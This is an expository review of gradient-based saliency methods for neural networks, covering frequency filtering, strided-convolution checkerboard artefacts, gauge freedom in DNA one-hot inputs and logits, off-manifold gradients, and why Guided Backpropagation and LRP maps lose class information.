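The effect was weaker on a vision transformer. The input gradient rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, and input × gradient stayed at 0.16, though SmoothGrad improved from 0.11 to 0.17. A standard vision transformer has fewer places where a grid can arise, because it doesn't repeatedly halve the image's resolution. Muzellec and colleagues say instead that transformers have no max-pooling or strides. This is not quite right, since a vision transformer begins by cutting the image into patches, which is equivalent to a convolution with a stride as wide as a patch.

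FORGrad sometimes made the score worse. On ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, the score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07. This is odd, because the tuning could have left the gradients unfiltered.

### What the FORGrad scores measure

The tuning and the test used different images but the same score. The gains therefore show that a cut-off chosen on one set of ImageNet images usually works on another. They are weaker evidence that the filtered maps are better explanations by other standards.

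The filter made almost no difference on a second measure, μFidelity. This measure removes random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the class score with the attributions of the removed pixels. The input gradient's score went from 0.40 to 0.39 and SmoothGrad's from 0.45 to 0.44. Muzellec and colleagues argue that μFidelity gives grainy maps higher scores, so it may hide a real improvement.

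The gains also came mostly from insertion. In a repeat of the test with random noise in place of missing pixels, filtering raised the input gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, but its deletion score worsened from 0.08 to 0.09. Deletion scores worsened slightly for five of the seven gradient-based methods. Filtered maps were better at identifying pixels that are enough to restore the prediction, but usually slightly worse at identifying those whose removal destroys it.

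It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing grids. In one of Muzellec and colleagues' examples, the best cut-off for input × gradient was 10 cycles per image, which on a 224-pixel image keeps only waves at least 22 pixels long. This removes the grids that repeat every 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels, but also real edges and textures of the same size. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which covers the use of gradients to generate images, similarly warns that penalising high frequencies also discourages legitimate features such as edges.

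Muzellec and colleagues give a separate argument that the high frequencies carry little information. They changed the input slightly and measured how accurately the gradient predicted the change in output. Filtering out the high frequencies barely increased the error, whereas replacing the gradient with zeros, noise or a shuffled copy increased it much more.

However, this result depends on which changes to the input one tests. Filtering out the gradient's high frequencies does not alter its prediction of how the output responds to a smooth change, such as brightening the whole picture. But when only one pixel changes, the prediction depends equally on every frequency. A pixel-level saliency map is supposed to show the effects of single pixels, so it can need fine detail in the gradient that is irrelevant to broad changes.

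### Later work on frequency filtering

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) tested FORGrad independently and reported much smaller gains. FORGrad raised the faithfulness score of the input gradient from 0.294 to 0.308 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.374 to 0.407.

Møller and colleagues label these as ResNet50 scores, but the unfiltered values are identical to their averages over four networks. Their separate ResNet50 results are 0.396 for the input gradient and 0.397 for Integrated Gradients. If the filtered scores are for ResNet50, filtering reduced the input gradient's score from 0.396 to 0.308. It seems more likely that all the gradient-based scores are averages and the label is wrong, in which case FORGrad helped a little. Either way, the test does not reproduce the large improvement in the original paper.

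Møller and colleagues' own method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce maps with good insertion and deletion scores. It averaged 0.494 over the four networks, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Optimising the score directly can evidently raise it more than tuning a single cut-off, but this makes it more important to ask what the score proves.

Yavari and colleagues perturb the low and high frequencies of the input image separately, with an adjustable balance between the two, instead of filtering the gradient. The best balance favoured low frequencies on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the transformer ViT-B/16, but high frequencies on Inception-v3 and MaxViT-T. The worst balance lowered the insertion score by 19–36%, depending on the network. A low-pass filter like FORGrad's can only suppress high frequencies, so it has no equivalent of the balance that worked best on Inception-v3 and MaxViT-T. The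 comparison is loose, though, because a fine pattern in the input need not produce a fine pattern in the gradient.

Yavari and colleagues' results also show that tuning a method on the score used to judge it can raise that score without consistently improving others. Choosing the balance for each image with a shortened insertion test raised the average insertion score from 0.425 to 0.460. They then checked the maps against hand-drawn boxes around the objects, using two measures on each of five networks. The match improved significantly in only three of the ten comparisons and worsened significantly in one. This supports their advice to check any method tuned on insertion with an independent measure, though it doesn't prove that the new maps are worse, because a faithful map can highlight things outside the box.

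### Hooks and surrogate layers

Herdt and colleagues (2024) address the grid at the strided convolutions instead of filtering the finished gradient. They compute maps for hidden layers, where the grid can dominate the picture, and compare three fixes.

The **backward hook** changes only the backward pass. At each strided convolution, it makes four copies of the gradient that the layer would normally pass back. One copy stays in place, one moves one position horizontally, one vertically, and one diagonally. The hook then passes back their average. In the blank-image example, every pixel gets (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the grid disappears.

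The **forward hook** applies the strided convolution to four shifted copies of its input and averages the outputs. Ordinary backpropagation through this altered layer then gives a smoothed gradient. However, the hook also changes the layer's output, and therefore the network's predictions.

The **bilinear surrogate** replaces each strided convolution with a 3×3 convolution, a bilinear downsampling step that blends neighbouring values, and another 3×3 convolution. Both convolutions have a stride of 1. Herdt and colleagues trained the new layers for ten epochs to reproduce the outputs of the old ones, while keeping the rest of the network frozen.

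The network's first strided convolution stays unchanged in all three cases, because computing the hidden-layer maps doesn't require passing the gradient through it. The table compares the repairs. The last three rows are averages for DeepLIFT maps, relative to the original network.

| | Surrogate | Backward hook | Forward hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 accuracy (originally 76.15%) | 76.05% | 76.15% | 73.00% |
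| ResNet34 accuracy (originally 73.29%) | 73.12% | 73.29% | 53.25% |
| Variation between neighbouring positions | −10.5% | −13.9% | −17.2% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | +2.14% | +0.84% | −7.02% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | +11.8% | +16.2% | +44.2% |

The forward hook gave the smoothest maps, but it lowered ResNet34's accuracy by 20 percentage points, so the maps explain a substantially different network. The surrogate predicts almost as well as the original. All three repairs worsened the deletion score. The best DeepLIFT maps of both ResNets score only around 0.045, so a 16% increase at that level is less than 0.01. Still, a repair that only removed noise should have improved the score.

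Herdt and colleagues recommend trying the backward hook first, because it needs no training, and then training a surrogate if the hidden-layer maps prove useful. In their examples from tumour scans, the surrogate's maps highlighted individual cell nuclei, while the original network's maps had strong checkerboard noise.

### When the grid is true

Herdt and colleagues suggest that the deletion scores are worse because strides make some pixels count more than others in the original network. The surrogate relies on its pixels more evenly, so removing the top few has less effect.

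The blank-image example shows how removing a grid can remove true information. The table compares the real drop in y with the drops predicted by the original and averaged gradients.

| Pixels set to zero | Actual drop in y | Original gradient | Averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left of a window | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right of a window | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| The whole window | 2 | 2 | 2 |

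The averaged gradient is correct for the window as a whole but wrong for every pixel in it. It has the wrong sign for the bottom right pixel, whose removal raises the output. The original grid correctly shows how the output depends on each pixel, so it isn't an artefact.

The backward hook gives the clearest evidence that this matters in trained networks. The hook doesn't change the network's predictions, so the deletion score must be worse because the averaged map ranks the positions less well. Part of the drop may simply come from the map being displaced, however. All the shifts go in the same direction, so the average moves the map by half a position at each strided layer. Where the network has already downsampled the image by a factor of 16, half a position is 8 input pixels.

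Herdt and colleagues' 2023 experiments also suggest that strided networks respond weakly to some pixels. The researchers reconstructed photographs of wild animals from the early activations of a ResNet50, either by adjusting the pixels with gradient descent, which left noise in the images because of the strides, or by using an image generator. They then compared the activations that the reconstructions and the originals produced in two other networks. In a ResNet34, which also has strided convolutions, the gradient-descent images were closer to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.974 against 0.954 for the generator's images. In a VGG19, which has no strided convolutions, the generator's images were closer, at 0.801 against 0.722. The noise may thus lie largely in pixels to which strided networks respond weakly. But ResNet34 also resembles ResNet50 in other ways, which could explain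 some of the difference.

Even when a grid is really present in the gradient, it can mislead someone reading the map. If the picture shifts one pixel to the right, the object moves but the grid doesn't, so the derivative at a pixel on a dog's eye may go from high to low. Odena and colleagues describe such a network as more sensitive to some pixels "for no good reason". Averaging over small shifts makes more sense for finding out whether the classifier relied on the dog's eye, though the result then describes the network's typical response to slightly shifted pictures. Finding the exact pixels an attacker could alter requires the unsmoothed gradient.

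### Removing the grid from the network

Changing the architecture avoids the mismatch between a smooth map and an uneven network. Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed Smooth Convolutional Layer for Avoiding Checkerboard Artifacts in CNNs*, put a fixed smoothing layer before each strided convolution and train the network with it in place. For a stride of 2, the simplest version combines the values in each 2×2 window with equal weights, moving one position at a time. In the backward pass, the layer combines neighbouring gradients in the same way. Any pattern that repeats every two pixels becomes constant, because every 2×2 window contains the same four numbers. The derivatives remain exact because the smoothing is part of the network.

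They trained four networks on CIFAR-10 with and without the extra layers, and test accuracy improved in every case:

| Network | Without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| VGG8 | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 85.2% | 86.3% |

Kinoshita and Kiya attribute the improvement to removing checkerboard patterns from the gradients that train the network. But the smoothing also changes the forward pass, and their experiment doesn't separate the two effects. They trained without data augmentation, and adding randomly shifted copies of the images, for example, might have produced some of the same benefit. They confirmed that the grid disappeared from the backward pass of one layer, but they did not test saliency maps. The guarantee covers only the grid that a stride creates from an even backward signal. ReLU gates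 and max-pooling can still make the signal uneven elsewhere in the network.

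## Gradient components in directions the data never take

The grid from a strided layer can show how the output depends on single pixels. Other parts of a gradient describe changes that no real input can undergo, so they have no effect on the network's predictions on real inputs.

The simplest case is a network that reads DNA. For each position in the sequence, it receives four numbers, one each for the letters A, C, G and T. The number for the letter present is 1 and the other three are 0, which is called one-hot encoding. Backpropagation computes a separate derivative for each number, as if each could change independently. But replacing one letter with another lowers one number from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the four always add up to 1.

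### The free direction in a one-hot input

Let F be a trained network's output and let v_A, v_C, v_G and v_T be the four values at one position. Now define another network:

F̃ = F + λ(v_A + v_C + v_G + v_T − 1)

The bracket is zero for every DNA sequence, so both networks make the same predictions and have the same training loss for any λ. But each of the four derivatives at that position differs by λ between the two networks. The data therefore cannot determine the gradient's component along (1, 1, 1, 1). This component depends on arbitrary factors such as the initial weights and can vary from one position to the next, so it looks like noise in the map.

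Subtracting (g · n)n from the gradient g, where n is the unit vector (½, ½, ½, ½), removes this component. The dot product g · n is half the sum of the four derivatives, and each entry of (g · n)n is half of that, so the correction subtracts the mean of the four derivatives from each one.

Suppose the letter present is C and the gradient is (0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6), with a mean of 0.75:

| | A | C | G | T |
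|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Gradient minus its mean | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Estimated change in output if this letter replaces C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Input × gradient gives C a score of 0.7, which suggests that C raises the output. The corrected score is −0.05, because the output is slightly lower with C than with the average letter.

Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, derive the same correction from mutations. Replacing letter b with letter c changes the output by about g_c − g_b, as in the last row of the table, and any shared λ cancels. Biologists usually score the letter present as the negative of the average change over all four letters, counting the letter itself as zero change. That gives g_b minus the mean gradient. For C, the score is −(0.2 + 0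 + 0.1 − 0.1)/4 = −0.05. Sasse and colleagues note that Majdandzic and colleagues had already reached this correction through the geometric argument.

Summing input × gradient over the four letters at the position also gives −0.05 if the baseline is 0.25 for every letter instead of 0. The error in the uncorrected score thus comes partly from the baseline of zeros, which represents neither a DNA letter nor an average of letters.

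*Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a general problem with models of biological sequences. It uses the physics term "gauge freedom" for a change in a model's parameters that leaves every prediction the same. The last two rows of the table correspond to two common ways of removing this freedom, and both preserve the differences between letters. Models with interactions between pairs of positions have seven more free directions for each pair, so subtracting the mean at each position does not make the interaction scores unique.

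### How well the corrected gradient predicts mutations

Sasse and colleagues tested the correction on a network that reads 251 letters of mouse DNA and predicts how accessible that stretch is in 81 types of immune cell. For 9,158 stretches from a chromosome left out of training, they ran the network on every possible single-letter change and compared the results with the corrected gradient's estimates. The average correlation was 0.7, and 87% of the correlations were at least 0.6. The raw gradient's correlations were consistently lower. When they scored only the letter present in the sequence, the corrected gradient had a smaller but still consistent advantage over input × gradient.

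For ten sequences of 20,000 letters, testing every mutation took 6,127 seconds, and the gradient estimate took 0.75 seconds.

A correlation of 0.7 still leaves about half the variance unexplained. Sasse and colleagues defend it by noting that exact mutation maps from networks with different initial weights had a correlation of only 0.58. That comparison is reassuring for a biologist looking for patterns that hold across networks, but less so for someone explaining one network, because the exact map for that network is available.

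Most of the remaining error probably comes from curvature, which subtracting a mean cannot fix. Agreement with the exact mutations peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the training data, then fell to 0.71 by the eleventh, when the network's predictions were best. Sasse and colleagues suspect that by then the network had learned interactions between letters, which a linear estimate misses. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) also distinguish noise caused by one-hot encoding from the instability of networks whose output changes too abruptly from one sequence to the next.

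### Adding the same function to every logit

A free direction can also occur at the output. The softmax gives class c the probability

p_c = e^(s_c) / Σⱼ e^(s_j)

where the s values are the logits. Adding the same function h(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by e^(h(x)), which cancels. Every probability stays the same for every possible input, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇h, which can be any vector at all. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that a single logit's gradient may contain no information about how the network tells classes apart.

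Take a two-class model with linear logits, and let h(x) = 10x₂:

| Gradient with respect to (x₁, x₂) | Original model | After adding 10x₂ to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| "Cat" logit | (3, 1) | (3, 11) |
| "Dog" logit | (1, 2) | (1, 12) |
| "Cat" minus "dog" | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |

Raising x₂ makes "cat" less likely in both models, because it raises the "dog" logit more. Yet in the altered model, x₂ seems to be the strongest evidence for a cat. The difference between the logits shows the effect correctly, since h cancels in the subtraction. Subtracting the average over all classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues propose, also works, and is the same operation as subtracting the mean over DNA letters.

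Gradients of probabilities also avoid the problem, but they shrink when the network is confident. The gradient of the difference between two logits avoids both problems, although the user has to choose the class to compare against. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* uses this difference to explain why a network classifies an RNA sequence as protein-coding or not.

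*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem in a pretrained VGG19 image classifier. A deliberate alteration to the network left the probabilities and their heat map unchanged, but made the heat map for a logit consistently highlight the upper left corner of the picture. This is a serious concern for an auditor examining someone else's network, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces a large shared function. Indeed, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient-based methods located the relevant region better when they explained logits than when they explained probabilities.

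### Why logit gradients have any structure

Logit gradients often highlight the object, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier's logits also serve as a rough model of what each class looks like. One can read a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images, so its gradient points towards images more typical of the class. On this view, a gradient map looks more sensible the more closely this density resembles the real distribution of images.

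To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Score matching pushed the implied density towards the real distribution, and anti-score-matching pushed it away. They trained another version with a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by following each network's gradient uphill from a random start, and measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class.

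| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

The anti-score-matched network was more accurate than the score-matched one but had the noisiest gradient maps, so accuracy does not determine how structured the gradients are.

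Srinivas and Fleuret also used the maps from all four networks to choose which pixels to remove from the standard network's input. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the standard network's own maps at finding pixels that network could do without. This result is hard to reconcile with treating the gradient as an explanation of the network it came from. A good score on this test can also reflect information about where objects usually are.

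They advise against using logit gradients for interpretation at all. The shared-function argument alone doesn't support advice that broad, because a shared function leaves the differences between logits unchanged. But they also show that a small, high-frequency wave can distort gradients that a shared function leaves unchanged. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000x) to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10.

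### Directions that lead away from natural images

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, most of which look like static. Researchers often model photographs as lying on or near a curved surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues argue in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) that training fixes the network's slopes only along this surface. The slopes in all other directions are free, as λ was for DNA, and there are many more of these directions than there are along the surface.

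They illustrate this with a bank that discriminates by gender. Its model gives weights of 0.9 to gender and 0.1 to income. The bank then adds tax paid as a feature. Tax is always 40% of income, so adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score changes nothing for any applicant, but it transforms the gradient:

| Gradient | Gender | Income | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
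| Altered model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Either model, after projection | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The altered model appears to depend almost entirely on finances. The last row shows the repair Anders and colleagues propose, which keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the data. For DNA, this projection is identical to subtracting the mean.

They then retrained image classifiers to make the explanation for every picture look like the number 42. The resulting maps closely resembled it, while accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. On FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, a single altered network produced misleading maps with the input gradient, input × gradient and Integrated Gradients. After projection, the maps of the original and altered networks looked alike and were considerably less noisy than before.

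Projection is harder for photographs than for DNA because no simple equation describes the surface that photographs lie on. Anders and colleagues estimated this surface for CIFAR-10 with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they say that the task is challenging and takes a lot of computation for datasets like ImageNet. An error in the estimated surface would also make the projection remove genuine parts of the gradient or leave spurious ones.

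### Why adversarially trained networks give cleaner maps

Training can instead shrink the gradient components in directions the data never take. In the DNA example, the squared length of the gradient is 2.30 before subtracting the mean and 0.05 afterwards. A penalty on large gradients would therefore favour the corrected network, which makes the same predictions as the original for every real sequence. However, the network needs the gradient components along the data to tell classes apart.

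Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use this argument to explain why robust networks, which resist small changes to their input, have cleaner maps. Adversarial training and gradient penalties are two ways to make a network robust, and neither uses information about which directions lie along the data.

Researchers tested the explanation on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with three robustness methods. They estimated the data surface with an autoencoder, added random noise either along the surface or at right angles to it, and measured how much the networks' output changed.

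- **With little or no robustness training,** the output was more sensitive to noise off the surface than to noise along it.
- **With moderate robustness training,** sensitivity off the surface fell, while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant.
- **With too much,** sensitivity along the surface fell as well, and accuracy dropped steeply.

To measure how closely the gradients resembled natural images, Srinivas and colleagues compared them with the directions in which a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, would change a picture to make it more typical. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at the intermediate level and then declined. The agreement across methods is good evidence that sensitivity off the surface contributes to noisy maps, though Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof that robust training must reduce this sensitivity. The comparison also measures only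 resemblance to image statistics, so it doesn't show whether the map predicts the effect of removing pixels.

In another experiment, they added a letter "A" that was irrelevant to the label to MNIST digits. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and adversarial training widened the gap considerably. Some of the cleaning may therefore come from ignoring irrelevant features, as Kim and colleagues suggested, as well as from flattening slopes that lead away from natural images.

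### The objection that the sensitivity is real

Off-data slopes are a true property of the network, and an attacker can use them to fool it, so calling them noise is open to objection. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that was 94.52% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack. Their strongest adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images to 86.27% but raised it to 44.81% under attack.

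The objection does not apply equally to all three cases. If a program always converts letters to one-hot values, nobody can move a DNA input along (1, 1, 1, 1), so the slope in that direction never affects an output. Adding the same function to every logit never affects a probability. But a digital image can contain any pixel values, so the slope in a direction away from natural images can affect a real prediction.

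For images, the choice of gradient depends on the question. The full gradient shows which small pixel changes would alter the output, including changes no camera would produce, which a security tester needs to know about. The projected gradient shows how the output responds as one natural image changes into another, which is closer to what people mean when they ask whether a classifier relied on the cow or the grass.

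Adversarial training, by contrast, changes the network being explained. Zhang and Zhu found that their adversarially trained networks had sparser maps that followed the outlines of objects, but also relied more on shape and less on texture. When they replaced the textures in Tiny ImageNet pictures but kept the shapes, the ordinary network still recognised 7.25% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly, while a strongly adversarially trained network recognised 18.81% of its own. The cleaner map may therefore be accurate for the retrained network without explaining the original any better.

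*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) changes only the backward pass of a trained network, for example by letting some signal through closed ReLU gates. On a ResNet50, changing an image by following the ordinary gradient uphill for ten steps produced mostly noisy, adversarial-looking changes, while following the altered signal produced recognisable features of the target class. Replacing gradients with this signal improved the average score in 46 of 60 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and localisation. But the altered signal is not the derivative of the output, so it cannot replace the gradient for finding the small changes an attacker could exploit.

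## Altered ReLU rules that redraw the input

DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation are older methods that also change how the backward signal passes through a ReLU. Their maps are much crisper than gradient maps and often trace the outline of the object. But they look nearly the same whichever class the user asks about, which suggests that they mostly redraw the input.

### Three rules for one gate

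The gradient passes the backward signal through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. DeconvNet passes the signal if the signal itself is positive, and Guided Backpropagation passes it only if both conditions hold.

In the two-input network from the first section, Guided Backpropagation gives the same result as the gradient because none of the network's backward signals is negative. Adding a third hidden unit, z₃ = x₁ − x₂, with an output weight of −4 makes all three rules give different results. At the input (3, 1), the hidden values are 5, −2 and 2, the output is 2·5 + 3·0 − 4·2 = 2, and the backward signal at the gates is (2, 3, −4).

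| | Signal after the gates | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (2, 0, −4) | −2 | 8 |
| DeconvNet | (2, 3, 0) | −1 | 7 |
| Guided Backpropagation | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 |

Raising x₁ lowers the output through the third unit. Guided Backpropagation discards that unit, so it gives x₁ a positive score. DeconvNet gives x₁ a negative score, but the sign is correct only by chance. The score comes from the second unit, which is switched off and has no effect on the output.

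Suppose the network has a second output, for another class, with weights 5, −1 and −2 on the same three units. Guided Backpropagation gives (5, 10), which is 2.5 times (2, 4). Programs rescale maps before drawing them, so the two classes would get identical pictures, even though their gradients, (−2, 8) and (3, 12), have opposite signs for x₁. The match is exact here because only one unit passes both gates, but something similar happens in networks with many units.

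### Recovering the picture from random filters

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain this with an untrained network. It applies N random filters to every patch of an image, passes the results through ReLUs, and computes each class score as a weighted sum of them. All weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation c. For a single patch u, the argument about Guided Backpropagation goes as follows:

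1. A filter w whose output weight is V contributes V·w to the map if V and w·u are both positive, and nothing otherwise.
2. With many filters, the sum is close to N times the average contribution. V and w are independent, so this average is the average of V (counting negative values as zero) times the average of w (counting filters with closed gates as zero).
3. The first average is c/√(2π) for every class.
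4. The filters with open gates all point to the same side as u. Their components at right angles to u cancel, while their components along u add up. The second average is therefore c/√(2π) times u/‖u‖, the patch scaled to length 1.
5. Each patch thus returns a copy of itself, and the overlapping copies add up to roughly the original image.

The class enters the calculation only through V, and step 3 removes it. The recovery is approximate even with unlimited filters, because a faint patch comes back as strongly as a bright one. Nie and colleagues recover the whole image by assuming that all patches have the same length.

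The same calculation gives noise for the gradient and DeconvNet. The gradient keeps negative values of V, so the first average is zero. DeconvNet ignores the forward gate, so filters on both sides of u contribute and the second average is zero. With max-pooling added, DeconvNet recovers the picture, because pooling sends the signal only to the position with the largest response, where the gate is usually open.

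The experiments matched these predictions. With 256 random filters and a photograph of a tabby cat, only Guided Backpropagation produced a recognisable cat. After Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, DeconvNet did too. The filters also have to be small, because accurate recovery requires more filters when they are larger. A fully connected network, in which each unit takes the whole image as input, did worse with 70,000 hidden units than the convolutional network did with 64 filters, even on a shrunken image.

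Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, proved a similar result for any weights that are equally likely to point in every direction, whether or not they are Gaussian. In a randomly weighted VGG16, non-Gaussian weights of this kind reproduced the image about as well as Gaussian ones, while weights that favoured some directions did much worse.

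Trained weights favour some directions too, so the proof does not carry over to trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters respond only to certain patches, such as those with edges, and that the map redraws only these. They tested this on VGG-16 in several ways:

- **Partly trained networks.** They loaded trained weights into the lower layers and left the rest random. Once the trained part reached the fifth and last block of convolutions, the Guided Backpropagation map looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. The layers that turn features into a classification made little difference to it.
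- **An adversarial image.** A tiny alteration made the network classify a panda as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two hardly changed.
- **Different classes.** Across 10,000 ImageNet pictures, the maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more with the gradient than with either altered rule.

### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. In the model-randomisation test described in the first section, they randomised 17 blocks of Inception v3 in turn, from the output down. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained, and got similar results.

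A second test shuffles the training labels. Networks trained this way on MNIST and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, but their accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. A map that explains what a normal network learned about the classes should therefore look different for these networks.

| Method | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
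|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients, input × gradient | Signs changed, picture still visible | Signs changed, picture still visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Changed, but still highlighted the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, did not change after weight randomisation either.

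The results for Integrated Gradients and input × gradient depend on the measure. The signed scores soon lost their rank correlation with the originals, but the correlation of the absolute values stayed high. To estimate how much similarity would arise by chance, Adebayo and colleagues compared 50 real gradient maps with random noise. All their similarity measures averaged within 0.002 of zero, so chance does not explain the remaining similarity.

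They compared the maps that failed with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no network or training data, and the two looked strikingly alike. Blacking out everything in the input except its edges also left the Guided Backpropagation map looking much the same. Their one-filter network, covered in the first section, shows how an untrained convolution can trace edges. The random-filter argument explains why Guided Backpropagation in particular fails, but the one-filter network does not, because its backward signal is 1 at every ReLU and the method therefore gives exactly the gradient.

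This matters in medicine, where a plausible map could reassure a doctor. For a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps before and after the network was completely randomised.

However, the result for complete randomisation is probably overstated. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed a bug in the original code that kept these maps identical when early layers were randomised. The correction fits the findings of Nie and colleagues, whose random VGG-16 redrew every detail of the image while the trained one left out much of the background. The failure for later layers still holds, since Sixt and colleagues reproduced it in their own experiments.

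### Products of non-negative matrices

Other altered rules lose information about the class in a different way. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and shares it out layer by layer, giving each unit's inputs credit according to how much they contributed to that unit. In a popular version, the z⁺ rule, only positive contributions count. An input with activation aᵢ and weight wᵢⱼ into unit j receives this share of the unit's credit:

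[aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [aₖwₖⱼ]⁺

where [ ]⁺ turns negative numbers into zero. Two other methods, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop, use the same rule.

Each step back through a layer therefore multiplies by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches rank one, so its columns all end up pointing in the same direction. Any starting vector then gives the same map except for its overall strength, and rescaling the map removes that difference.

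Two small matrices are enough to show the effect. Let B belong to the later layer and A to the earlier one:

```
B = | 0.6  0.3 |      A = | 0.7  0.4 |
    | 0.4  0.7 |          | 0.3  0.6 |
```

The backward pass starts with (1, 0) to explain "cat" and (0, 1) to explain "dog", then multiplies by B and by A.

| | "Cat" | "Dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the output | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
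| After B | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.84 |
| After A | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.49, 0.51) | 0.98 |

Each layer mixes the entries and shrinks the gap between the two vectors to 0.3 of its previous size. After ten such layers, their entries would differ by only 0.000006. Negative matrix entries can prevent this. If the top right entry of each matrix is negative, the cosine similarity is 0.18 after B and 0.04 after A, so the two classes keep clearly different maps.

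The common direction still depends on the weights of the earlier layers, and on the image because the matrices include the activations. So the map can look like a sensible picture of the object while containing almost no information about the final decision.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on a VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images. They compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures and equals 1 for identical pictures.

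- **Changing the class.** For the methods that converge in this way, the maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1. For the other methods it was between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical.
- **Randomising the weights.** The methods split into the same two groups. In the first, SSIM stayed close to 1 even after some of the convolutional layers were random.
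- **Randomising the backward signal.** The researchers started the backward pass from two random vectors and tracked their cosine similarity on the way to the input. With most of the altered rules it reached at least 0.99. In the six-layer network, the z⁺ rule's median was above 0.999999.

DeepLIFT was the only altered method that passed. Its rule lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the others. This is strong evidence that the other methods fail because they discard the interaction.

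The theorem does not cover Guided Backpropagation, whose matrices contain negative weights and whose extra gate makes the backward pass nonlinear. It does not cover RectGrad either, the thresholding method discussed with noisy maps, although RectGrad too was insensitive to later layers in these experiments. For this group of methods, Sixt and colleagues cite Nie and colleagues' argument.

Zheng and colleagues propose one explanation for both groups. All these rules discard negative terms, so at every layer the backward signal aligns more closely with the activations, and at the bottom it resembles the image. In VGG16, the cosine similarity between map and image did rise as more layers used an altered rule. To challenge the rank-one account, they deleted nearly all the weights in the top layers instead of randomising them. The maps lost much of their content, which they take as evidence that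 the maps are not inherently independent of the top layers. But the theorem excludes matrices with columns of zeros or columns at right angles to each other, and deleting most of the weights is likely to produce both, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem.

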